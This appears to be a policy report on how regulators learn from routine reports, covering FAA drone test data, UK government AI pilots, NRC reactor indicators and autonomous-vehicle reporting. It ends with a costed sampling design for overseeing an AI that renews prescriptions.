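GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) found that seven sites had hosted about 15,000 test flights since 2015, for purposes ranging from inspecting utilities to carrying passengers. The FAA had collected data on the flights throughout that period. Officials told the auditors they intended to make more use of the data, but the agency had no plan for analysing it, as General Aviation News (2020) reported.

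A plan for analyzing the data mattered because the flights had so little in common. A total of 15,000 flights means little if some tested cameras on power lines and others tested passenger aircraft. An analyst would need to choose a question, such as how often a drone loses contact with its operator, and then find the flights with the data to answer it. If the sites had never recorded that data, the FAA would discover this only when somebody tried the analysis, possibly years later.

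The FAA objected that the findings misdescribed its management of the programme. It accepted only part of the recommendation to write an analysis plan, saying it could not share data belonging to private users of the sites, according to Federal Times' *The FAA’s use of drone program data doesnt fly with the GAO* (2020). This was a fair objection to publishing the data but a weak one to analysing them internally. GAO added wording that limited any new data requests to those the FAA had authority to make.

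The FAA was also wary of publishing more about the research, partly to avoid seeming to promote particular sites. Representatives of all seven sites, and 13 of the 18 users whom GAO interviewed, said there was little public information about the research. GAO thought the agency could explain how the tests informed its plans without revealing anyone's secrets.

In September 2020, about five years after the data began to arrive, the FAA issued an analysis plan. The plan set out how analysts would work and which questions they would try to answer, including whether any findings justified new steps towards allowing complex flights. The agency also improved its website. GAO marked both recommendations as implemented.

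That status means the FAA wrote a plan, not that the analysis changed a rule. GAO concluded only that the agency should now be better placed to use the data, and it is unclear which drone rules, if any, drew on the 15,000 flights. The FAA has been slow to set measures elsewhere too. In a related review of the FAA's drone traffic management, GAO recommended performance goals and measures, and it still listed that recommendation as open after the FAA sent an update in March 2026.

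### AI pilots in British government

British government departments run pilots of AI tools in their own work, such as tools that draft text, take minutes or sort images. In these pilots the government learns as a user of AI rather than as its regulator, but the lessons can get lost in the same way.

The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, reported on these pilots in March 2025. Its report, *Use of AI in Government*, drew on a survey of 87 public bodies, of which 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The committee found that the responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had "no systematic mechanism" for bringing the lessons together. It warned that departments might pay to repeat each other's work.

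Some of the reports did not exist, a problem that analysts can't fix. By January 2025, public bodies had published only 33 records on a government website meant to explain the algorithms they use in decisions.

The government accepted the criticism. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) set May 2026 as the target for a structured process that would collect findings from a group of pilots called the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, evaluate them and turn them into guides and case studies.

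There has been some progress. In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that an online AI Knowledge Hub held use cases, guidance and prompts, and that a network of practitioners was open to all public sector workers (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In March 2026 the government reviewed a scheme that had lent central experts to one of the exemplar projects, and said the scheme had produced reusable lessons (UK government's *Prime Minister's AI Exemplars*). In June the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) gave a public account of the programme's first ten months.

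Evidence that anyone used the lessons is harder to find. Dunton's *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Treasury set up a panel of outside experts, partly to test whether departments were sharing lessons effectively. The Treasury evidently wasn't sure that they were. In May DSIT's most senior official wrote to the committee to postpone several other deadlines. Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), doesn't mention the recommendation on pilots, so it is unclear whether the department considers that work finished.

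The clearest decision came in 2026, when DSIT closed several internal pilots, including Redbox, which summarised policy papers, and Caddy, a chatbot for Citizens Advice staff. The minister said the pilots had shown that AI could make office work more efficient, but that widely available products had overtaken several of them. DSIT promised to share the findings through the Knowledge Hub, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Closing a pilot because a better product exists is sensible, but a department could make that decision by looking at the market, without evaluating the pilot.

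### Why companies may send too much

Even a diligent regulator can miss a warning among thousands of other reports. Controllers filed 172,518 compulsory reports about the airspace around Washington's airport over 11 years, and 90 of them, about one in 1,900, described close calls between helicopters and airliners.

In a 2010 article, *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the American law professor Wendy Wagner explained how the law can encourage companies to send regulators too much information. A US agency writing a rule has to consider the comments it receives, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important one. A company that leaves an argument out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later. Companies therefore have good reason to include everything and little reason to be brief. Officials have to read it all, while groups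 with fewer staff struggle to keep up. Wagner calls this information capture, because a company can gain influence over a decision by making the record too large for anyone else to master.

Wagner was writing about rulemaking, so her argument applies to routine reports only by analogy. The incentives are the closest match. If a regulator can punish a company for leaving something out but never for including too much, a cautious lawyer will include anything that might be required. The drug companies whose urgent safety reports mostly contained nothing new for the FDA faced that choice, and they could bury the useful reports without intending any harm.

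Companies in AI trials have mostly pushed for less reporting. Waymo, Nuro and Zoox, for example, all asked California for narrower reports. Reports cost money to prepare, and the public may use them against the company. Over-reporting is more likely where staff can generate text cheaply and the regulator keeps it confidential. Utah's monthly excerpts from prescribing cases could become an example if the office asked for many more of them, but the volume is currently small.

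### What an unread report can still do

Supporters of routine reports can reply that a report does some good even if the regulator never opens it, because the company has to look at its own operation to describe it. A manager who must sign a monthly count of failures will at least see the count, and may ask why it rose.

The best evidence for this comes from reports that somebody outside the company might read. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts before and after a federal rule made them tell customers about water quality every year. Larger suppliers had to mail the report to each household. They estimated that this requirement cut total violations by those suppliers by 30% to 44%, and more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

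But the suppliers already had to test their water and send results to the regulator, so much of the improvement came from adding readers rather than from compiling the figures. Similarly, in the study of American pollution monitors described earlier, air was cleaner on the days when the monitors ran. Companies and officials seem to respond when they expect someone to look. A filer that learns over several years that nobody reads its reports will probably take less care, although direct evidence on this is scarce.

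Outsiders have made good use of some filings, such as California's disengagement reports and the crash and mileage data that IIHS used to check Waymo's safety claims. This depended on publication, which the DMV's new rules make less certain.

Even published reports may go unread. In April 2024, nine months before the Washington collision, an airline pilot told NASA's voluntary reporting scheme about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter while approaching the airport. The pilot had received no warning from controllers and suggested better separation between landing airliners and helicopters on the river. NASA's database is open to anyone, but the airline, the pilots' union, the controllers' union and the Army all told the NTSB that they had not identified a heightened risk of collision near the airport before the accident.

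A single report among thousands is easy to overlook, and reporters and researchers tend to search databases of reports after a disaster. Publication works better when an outsider has an ongoing interest in one set of figures, as San Francisco's transport agency has in stuck robotaxis. The FAA also stopped updating its searchable public database of near collisions in 2021 because of a software change.

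### Software that reads the reports

AI tools can make free text much easier to analyse, and some authorities already use them. For the Washington investigation, the FAA used an AI model to sort reports of close calls between airliners and helicopters by theme. The themes included missed warnings from controllers, abandoned landings and evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33, where the collision happened. The British government is still developing Consult, a tool for analysing responses to public consultations. It should help officials with the kind of overload that Wagner described.

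The FAA's analysis came after the accident, when investigators knew to ask about helicopters near this airport. Software could run the same search every month at every airport, which no team of readers could do. It would produce many themes, most of which would not precede a crash, and somebody would still have to decide which ones deserved a response. The FAA's reviewers faced that decision with the 874 flagged encounters, and they treated them mainly as a question of whether anyone had broken the rules.

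AI tools can't supply missing data either. If an airliner doesn't record its low-altitude warnings, or a company's form has no field for the time an emergency dispatcher spends on hold, a model can't find that information even by reading every filing. The same tools also make it easier for companies to write long reports, so if a regulator asks for more text because it can now process it, the useful part may grow more slowly than the rest.

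## What would make a routine report worth requiring?

The choices that matter are what to ask for and who will use the reports, and officials make them before any report arrives. The table compares five schemes from earlier sections. The robotaxi row describes the CPUC's rules since 2025, and the clinical trial row describes trials that have a data monitoring committee.

| Scheme | Exposure recorded | Common definitions | Independent check | Named reader | Decision attached | Protection from punishment | Public access |
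|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Test miles only | On paper, but companies counted differently | None routine | None specified | None fixed | No | Full |
| Robotaxi trip reports | Every trip | Yes | None routine | CPUC staff in general | None fixed | No | Partial, with confidentiality claims |
| Utah's monthly reports | Every request | Only within one company's agreement | Began after launch | The AI office in general | Move to the next phase, with no published pass mark for Doctronic | No | Summary figures |
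| Clinical trial monitoring | Every patient, by arm | Within each trial's protocol | Independent statistician and committee | The committee | Continue, change or stop | No | Final results, often late or missing |
| Flight data monitoring | Recorded flights | Partial, since each airline sets its own limits | FAA inspector sees trends every quarter | Airline analysts | Change training or procedures | Yes, except for crimes and deliberate acts | None |

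All five schemes record exposure, so exposure alone can't explain why some led regularly to decisions and others rarely did.

The schemes differ most clearly in who reads the data and what decisions follow. Trial committees and airline analysts review the data on a schedule and then make a decision. The two Californian schemes required neither a scheduled review nor a decision, and their reports seldom affected a permit. But the main readers in the two stronger schemes work outside the regulator, so an agency that copied the arrangement might not get the same results.

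Public access and protection from punishment don't follow this pattern. Disengagement reports were the most open of the five, but the DMV took no known action against a company because its rate rose. Airlines and the FAA have used flight data, the most secret of the five, to fix dangerous procedures. This is a reason to doubt that publication alone makes a regulator learn. It is not a reason to prefer secrecy, since outsiders could check Waymo's safety claims only because the data were public.

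Five cases are too few to prove which feature matters. Seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the table covers five. It also leaves out other features that occur alongside these seven. For instance, airlines had agreed on what a good landing looks like long before they pooled any data.

### When nearly every indicator is green

American nuclear regulation has most of the features in the table, including common definitions, inspectors on site, published results and a fixed response to bad figures. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025) describes the current system, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced in 2000. Each plant reports figures every quarter, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC colours each figure green if it is within the expected range, and white, yellow or red as concern rises.

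Full-time inspectors at each plant and others from regional offices grade the problems they find with the same colours. The NRC combines the indicators and inspection findings in an "action matrix" with five columns, which run from ordinary inspection to an order that can shut the plant. A white indicator leads to an extra inspection without anyone having to argue for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* gives an example from 2016, when a reactor's fourth unplanned shutdown turned an indicator white. The advocacy group regards this as a warning before the risk has grown.

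Such warnings are rare. From 2001 to 2005, only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator reports were not green, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006). The NRC had set the thresholds so that about 5% of plants would cross each one, but fewer than 1% did. Industry officials took this as a sign of good performance. Several plant managers also told the auditors they ran their plants to stay within the thresholds, often acting well before a figure crossed one.

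A safety regulator should want early action, provided that it fixes the plant and not only the reported figure. At one plant, the indicator for the emergency warning system had always been green, although inspectors noted that the system did not always work. The auditors reported concerns that the indicators had not identified poorly performing plants as early as the NRC had hoped.

Inspections produced the more alarming results, with 12 yellow or red findings in those five years, while no indicator was worse than white. But inspectors could miss things too. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking tubes had corroded a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. The plant's ratings for that quarter were all green, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. GAO found that the NRC had let the plant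 delay the shutdown in which it would check the tubes. Pairing reports with inspections is a sound idea, but it fails if neither covers the part that is wearing away.

In 2026 the NRC cited the green indicators as one reason to inspect less. According to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the average number of non-green indicators a year was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in the previous 15 years. The plan, together with earlier changes and a separate proposal on security, would cut inspection hours by 38%. Commissioners approved it in March, and *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* (2026) lists the fall in non-green indicators among the reasons for approval.

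The indicators therefore influenced a decision, which meets this report's standard for regulatory learning. It is harder to judge whether the decision was wise. The NRC also had evidence that events that could have led to an accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years and that unplanned shutdowns had roughly halved, and both are difficult to hide. But the improvement happened while the old inspections were in place, so it doesn't show that plants would do as well with fewer inspections.

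The NRC also ended its separate inspection of whether plants report their indicators correctly, because it had found few errors, and moved the important parts into other inspections. The agency will therefore do less to check the figures that helped justify lighter inspections. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) orders a later assessment of the combined changes and allows the agency to restore inspections if safety declines significantly.

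That assessment will have to account for a change in what inspectors write down. The NRC raised the threshold for recording minor problems and expects to document fewer findings of very low significance as a result (*Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). Plants must still correct the problems, but inspectors told the GAO in 2006 that they used these minor findings to spot trends.

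In the ten years to 2024, every non-green NRC indicator involved a plant disruption that inspectors would have followed up anyway. NRC staff had planned to rewrite the whole set of indicators, but gave up after deciding that the benefits would be smaller than expected. Industry had told them that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. A regulator should therefore ask which bad result on a proposed measure would reveal something it would not otherwise find out.

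### Four views of what to require

Companies want a few safety-related measures that a computer can fill in. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) called California's proposed reporting "impracticable and overly burdensome", but accepted that the DMV should have all the data it needs to judge safety. The best argument for short, automatic reports is that a sensor applies a threshold the same way every time, whereas Waymo and Apple staff had to decide which takeovers counted. Less detail can also protect third parties. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, warned that reports on each self-driving lorry could expose confidential information about customers.

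The drawback of automatic reports is that they leave out whatever nobody thought to measure.

Cities and advocates want detailed data that anyone can examine. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asks the DMV for defined risk thresholds, specific measures and data complete enough to calculate rates. People who share the road with a test vehicle never agreed to take part in the trial, and city staff often know which junction or fire station a stuck car will affect. Publication also lets outsiders compare sources. California Legislature's *AB3061*, a 2024 bill, stated that the DMV's data were inconsistent with what the same companies told the federal government, a problem that is much easier to find when both sets are public.

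San Francisco's proposal might also suit some companies. The SFCTA has promoted permits based on performance, and a company that knew the pass mark in advance could plan its expansion around it. But published figures would bring back the incentives for gaming described earlier.

Safety specialists who favour protected reporting want it for mistakes that leave no other trace, as in aviation. A sensor can log a takeover, but only the test driver knows that she was looking away for two seconds beforehand, and she probably won't report it if she expects punishment.

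A fourth group would replace most routine reports with audits, inspections or access to logs on demand. An inspector can choose what to look at without warning, so the company can't clean up the sample beforehand, and it doesn't have to file reports that nobody will read. The nuclear record supports this group, since inspectors made all the most serious findings. But inspection takes a lot of labour. Before the cuts, the NRC's routine programme required about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site.

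Access on demand costs less than routine reporting, but an official with no routine figures would mostly learn what to ask for from crashes, complaints and the news. Answers can also be slow to arrive. After companies objected, the California DMV dropped its proposed deadlines for answering requests for information, and it now expects a good-faith effort within a reasonable time.

Much of this disagreement comes from expecting one report to serve every purpose. Companies can send automatic counts to the regulator, inspectors can check a sample of the underlying cases, and staff can report their mistakes confidentially to a separate office. The remaining conflict is between a city that wants every event published and a company that regards its events as trade secrets. Even the compromise suggested earlier for robotaxi stoppages, publishing totals and sharing the details with emergency planners,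 would not satisfy a resident who wants to know about her own street.

### A design for 30,000 cases a year

Suppose a state lets a company's AI renew prescriptions in a one-year trial. Patients make 30,000 requests, or 2,500 a month. Each month, the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions without a doctor checking first and passes the other 500 requests to a doctor.

Lin and colleagues advise starting from the decision the evidence must support. Here, the regulator must decide at the end of the year whether the AI may continue without prior checks. Before the launch, it announces that it will refuse unless the evidence rules out serious errors in 1% or more of renewals. The 1% limit is a judgement about acceptable risk, and officials should make it openly, before they see results they might want to excuse.

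A serious error is a renewal that a doctor with the patient's full medical record would have refused because it could cause serious harm. The company can't count these errors itself, because its AI would have refused the renewal if it had recognised the danger. Instead, the company files one row for every request, with the date, drug, software version and outcome. Software also flags renewals that break a simple rule, such as a metformin renewal for a patient with no recent kidney test. The company writes a description only when reviewers find a serious error.

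After the company files its monthly data, the regulator picks 100 of the 2,000 renewals at random. It hires doctors, at the company's expense, to review those renewals using the patients' full records. The regulator also has someone call ten patients a month to ask whether the AI missed anything in their conversation. After a major software update, the doctors check another 300 renewals. If they find no serious errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the new version's serious error rate.

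The monthly samples add up to 1,200 renewals a year. If the true error rate were 1%, reviewers would expect to find 12 serious errors, and would find six or fewer less than 5% of the time. The regulator can therefore allow at most six. An AI with a true rate of 0.25% would pass about 97% of the time, but one at 0.5% would pass only about 60% of the time. If officials thought 0.5% was good enough, they would need a larger sample to pass such an AI reliably.

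The regulator also needs a faster alarm. If reviewers find three serious errors in one month's sample, or seven in total during the year, doctors go back to checking every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. If an update suddenly raised the error rate to 5%, the monthly alarm would have a nearly 90% chance of going off in the first full month. With an error rate of 0.25%, it would go off by chance in about one year in 40.

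An alarm raised by one month's report should stand even if the next month's figures are good. The NRC's commissioners agreed in 2023 that a non-green indicator should keep counting against a plant until inspectors have satisfactorily finished their follow-up, even if the figure recovers first, according to NRC's *Calendar Year 2022 Reactor Oversight Process Program Area Evaluations* (2023). The same rule in an AI trial would stop the company from avoiding follow-up by waiting for a better month.

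Each report would go to one named official, with a named deputy, who would have ten working days to answer it in writing. The official would have to choose whether to change nothing, ask a question, restrict the trial or pause it, and give a reason. The regulator would publish the answers next to the monthly totals, and the head of the agency would have to explain any late answer in public. Like a data monitoring committee, the official would have to record a conclusion even when nothing is wrong.

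Every optional measure lapses after 12 months unless the official can point to a question, restriction or decision that it informed, or to a plausible result that would have led to one. The second condition protects measures that are useful even though they have never revealed a problem. To check that such a measure still works, the regulator could plant a few fake cases with known errors and see whether the company's software flags them. The regulator would drop a patient satisfaction score that nobody has acted on, but keep the count of requests and the random sample because the other figures depend on them.

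Regulators can drop a measure and still oversee what it covered. In 2023 NRC staff recommended dropping the indicator for emergency sirens, because a national alert system had made siren maintenance less relevant. Inspectors would still check how each plant warned its neighbours.

### What the reviewing would cost

The most important assumption is that a doctor needs 15 minutes for each case. This is a guess, so the regulator should time the first 50 reviews and use the measured time instead.

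| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly samples | 1,200 renewals at 15 minutes | 300 |
| Checks after updates | Two major updates, 300 renewals each, at 15 minutes | 150 |
| Second reviews | One renewal in five, or 360, at 15 minutes | 90 |
| Patient calls | 120 calls at 30 minutes | 60 |
| Official's reading and answers | 8 hours a month | 96 |
| Following up serious errors | Five errors at 10 hours | 50 |
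| **Total** | | **746** |

That is less than half of one full-time job. The total would be about 1,290 hours if each review took 30 minutes, and about 390 if each took five. Checking all 24,000 renewals at 15 minutes each would take 6,000 hours. A trial ten times as large would need about the same sample size and number of reviewers, because the sample's precision depends almost entirely on how many renewals doctors check.

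With another 300 hours of review, the regulator could compare the AI with ordinary doctors, a comparison that Utah lacks. It could mix in 1,200 renewals that ordinary doctors had approved, without telling the reviewers which were which. A 1% limit on the AI's serious errors would look too strict if doctors made such errors in 2% of renewals, and lax if they made almost none.

The sample would probably still miss rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 10,000 renewals would happen two or three times in the year, but the monthly samples would have only about an 11% chance of including one. The regulator would have to rely on incident reports from hospitals and families, and on staff who felt safe enough to report near misses.
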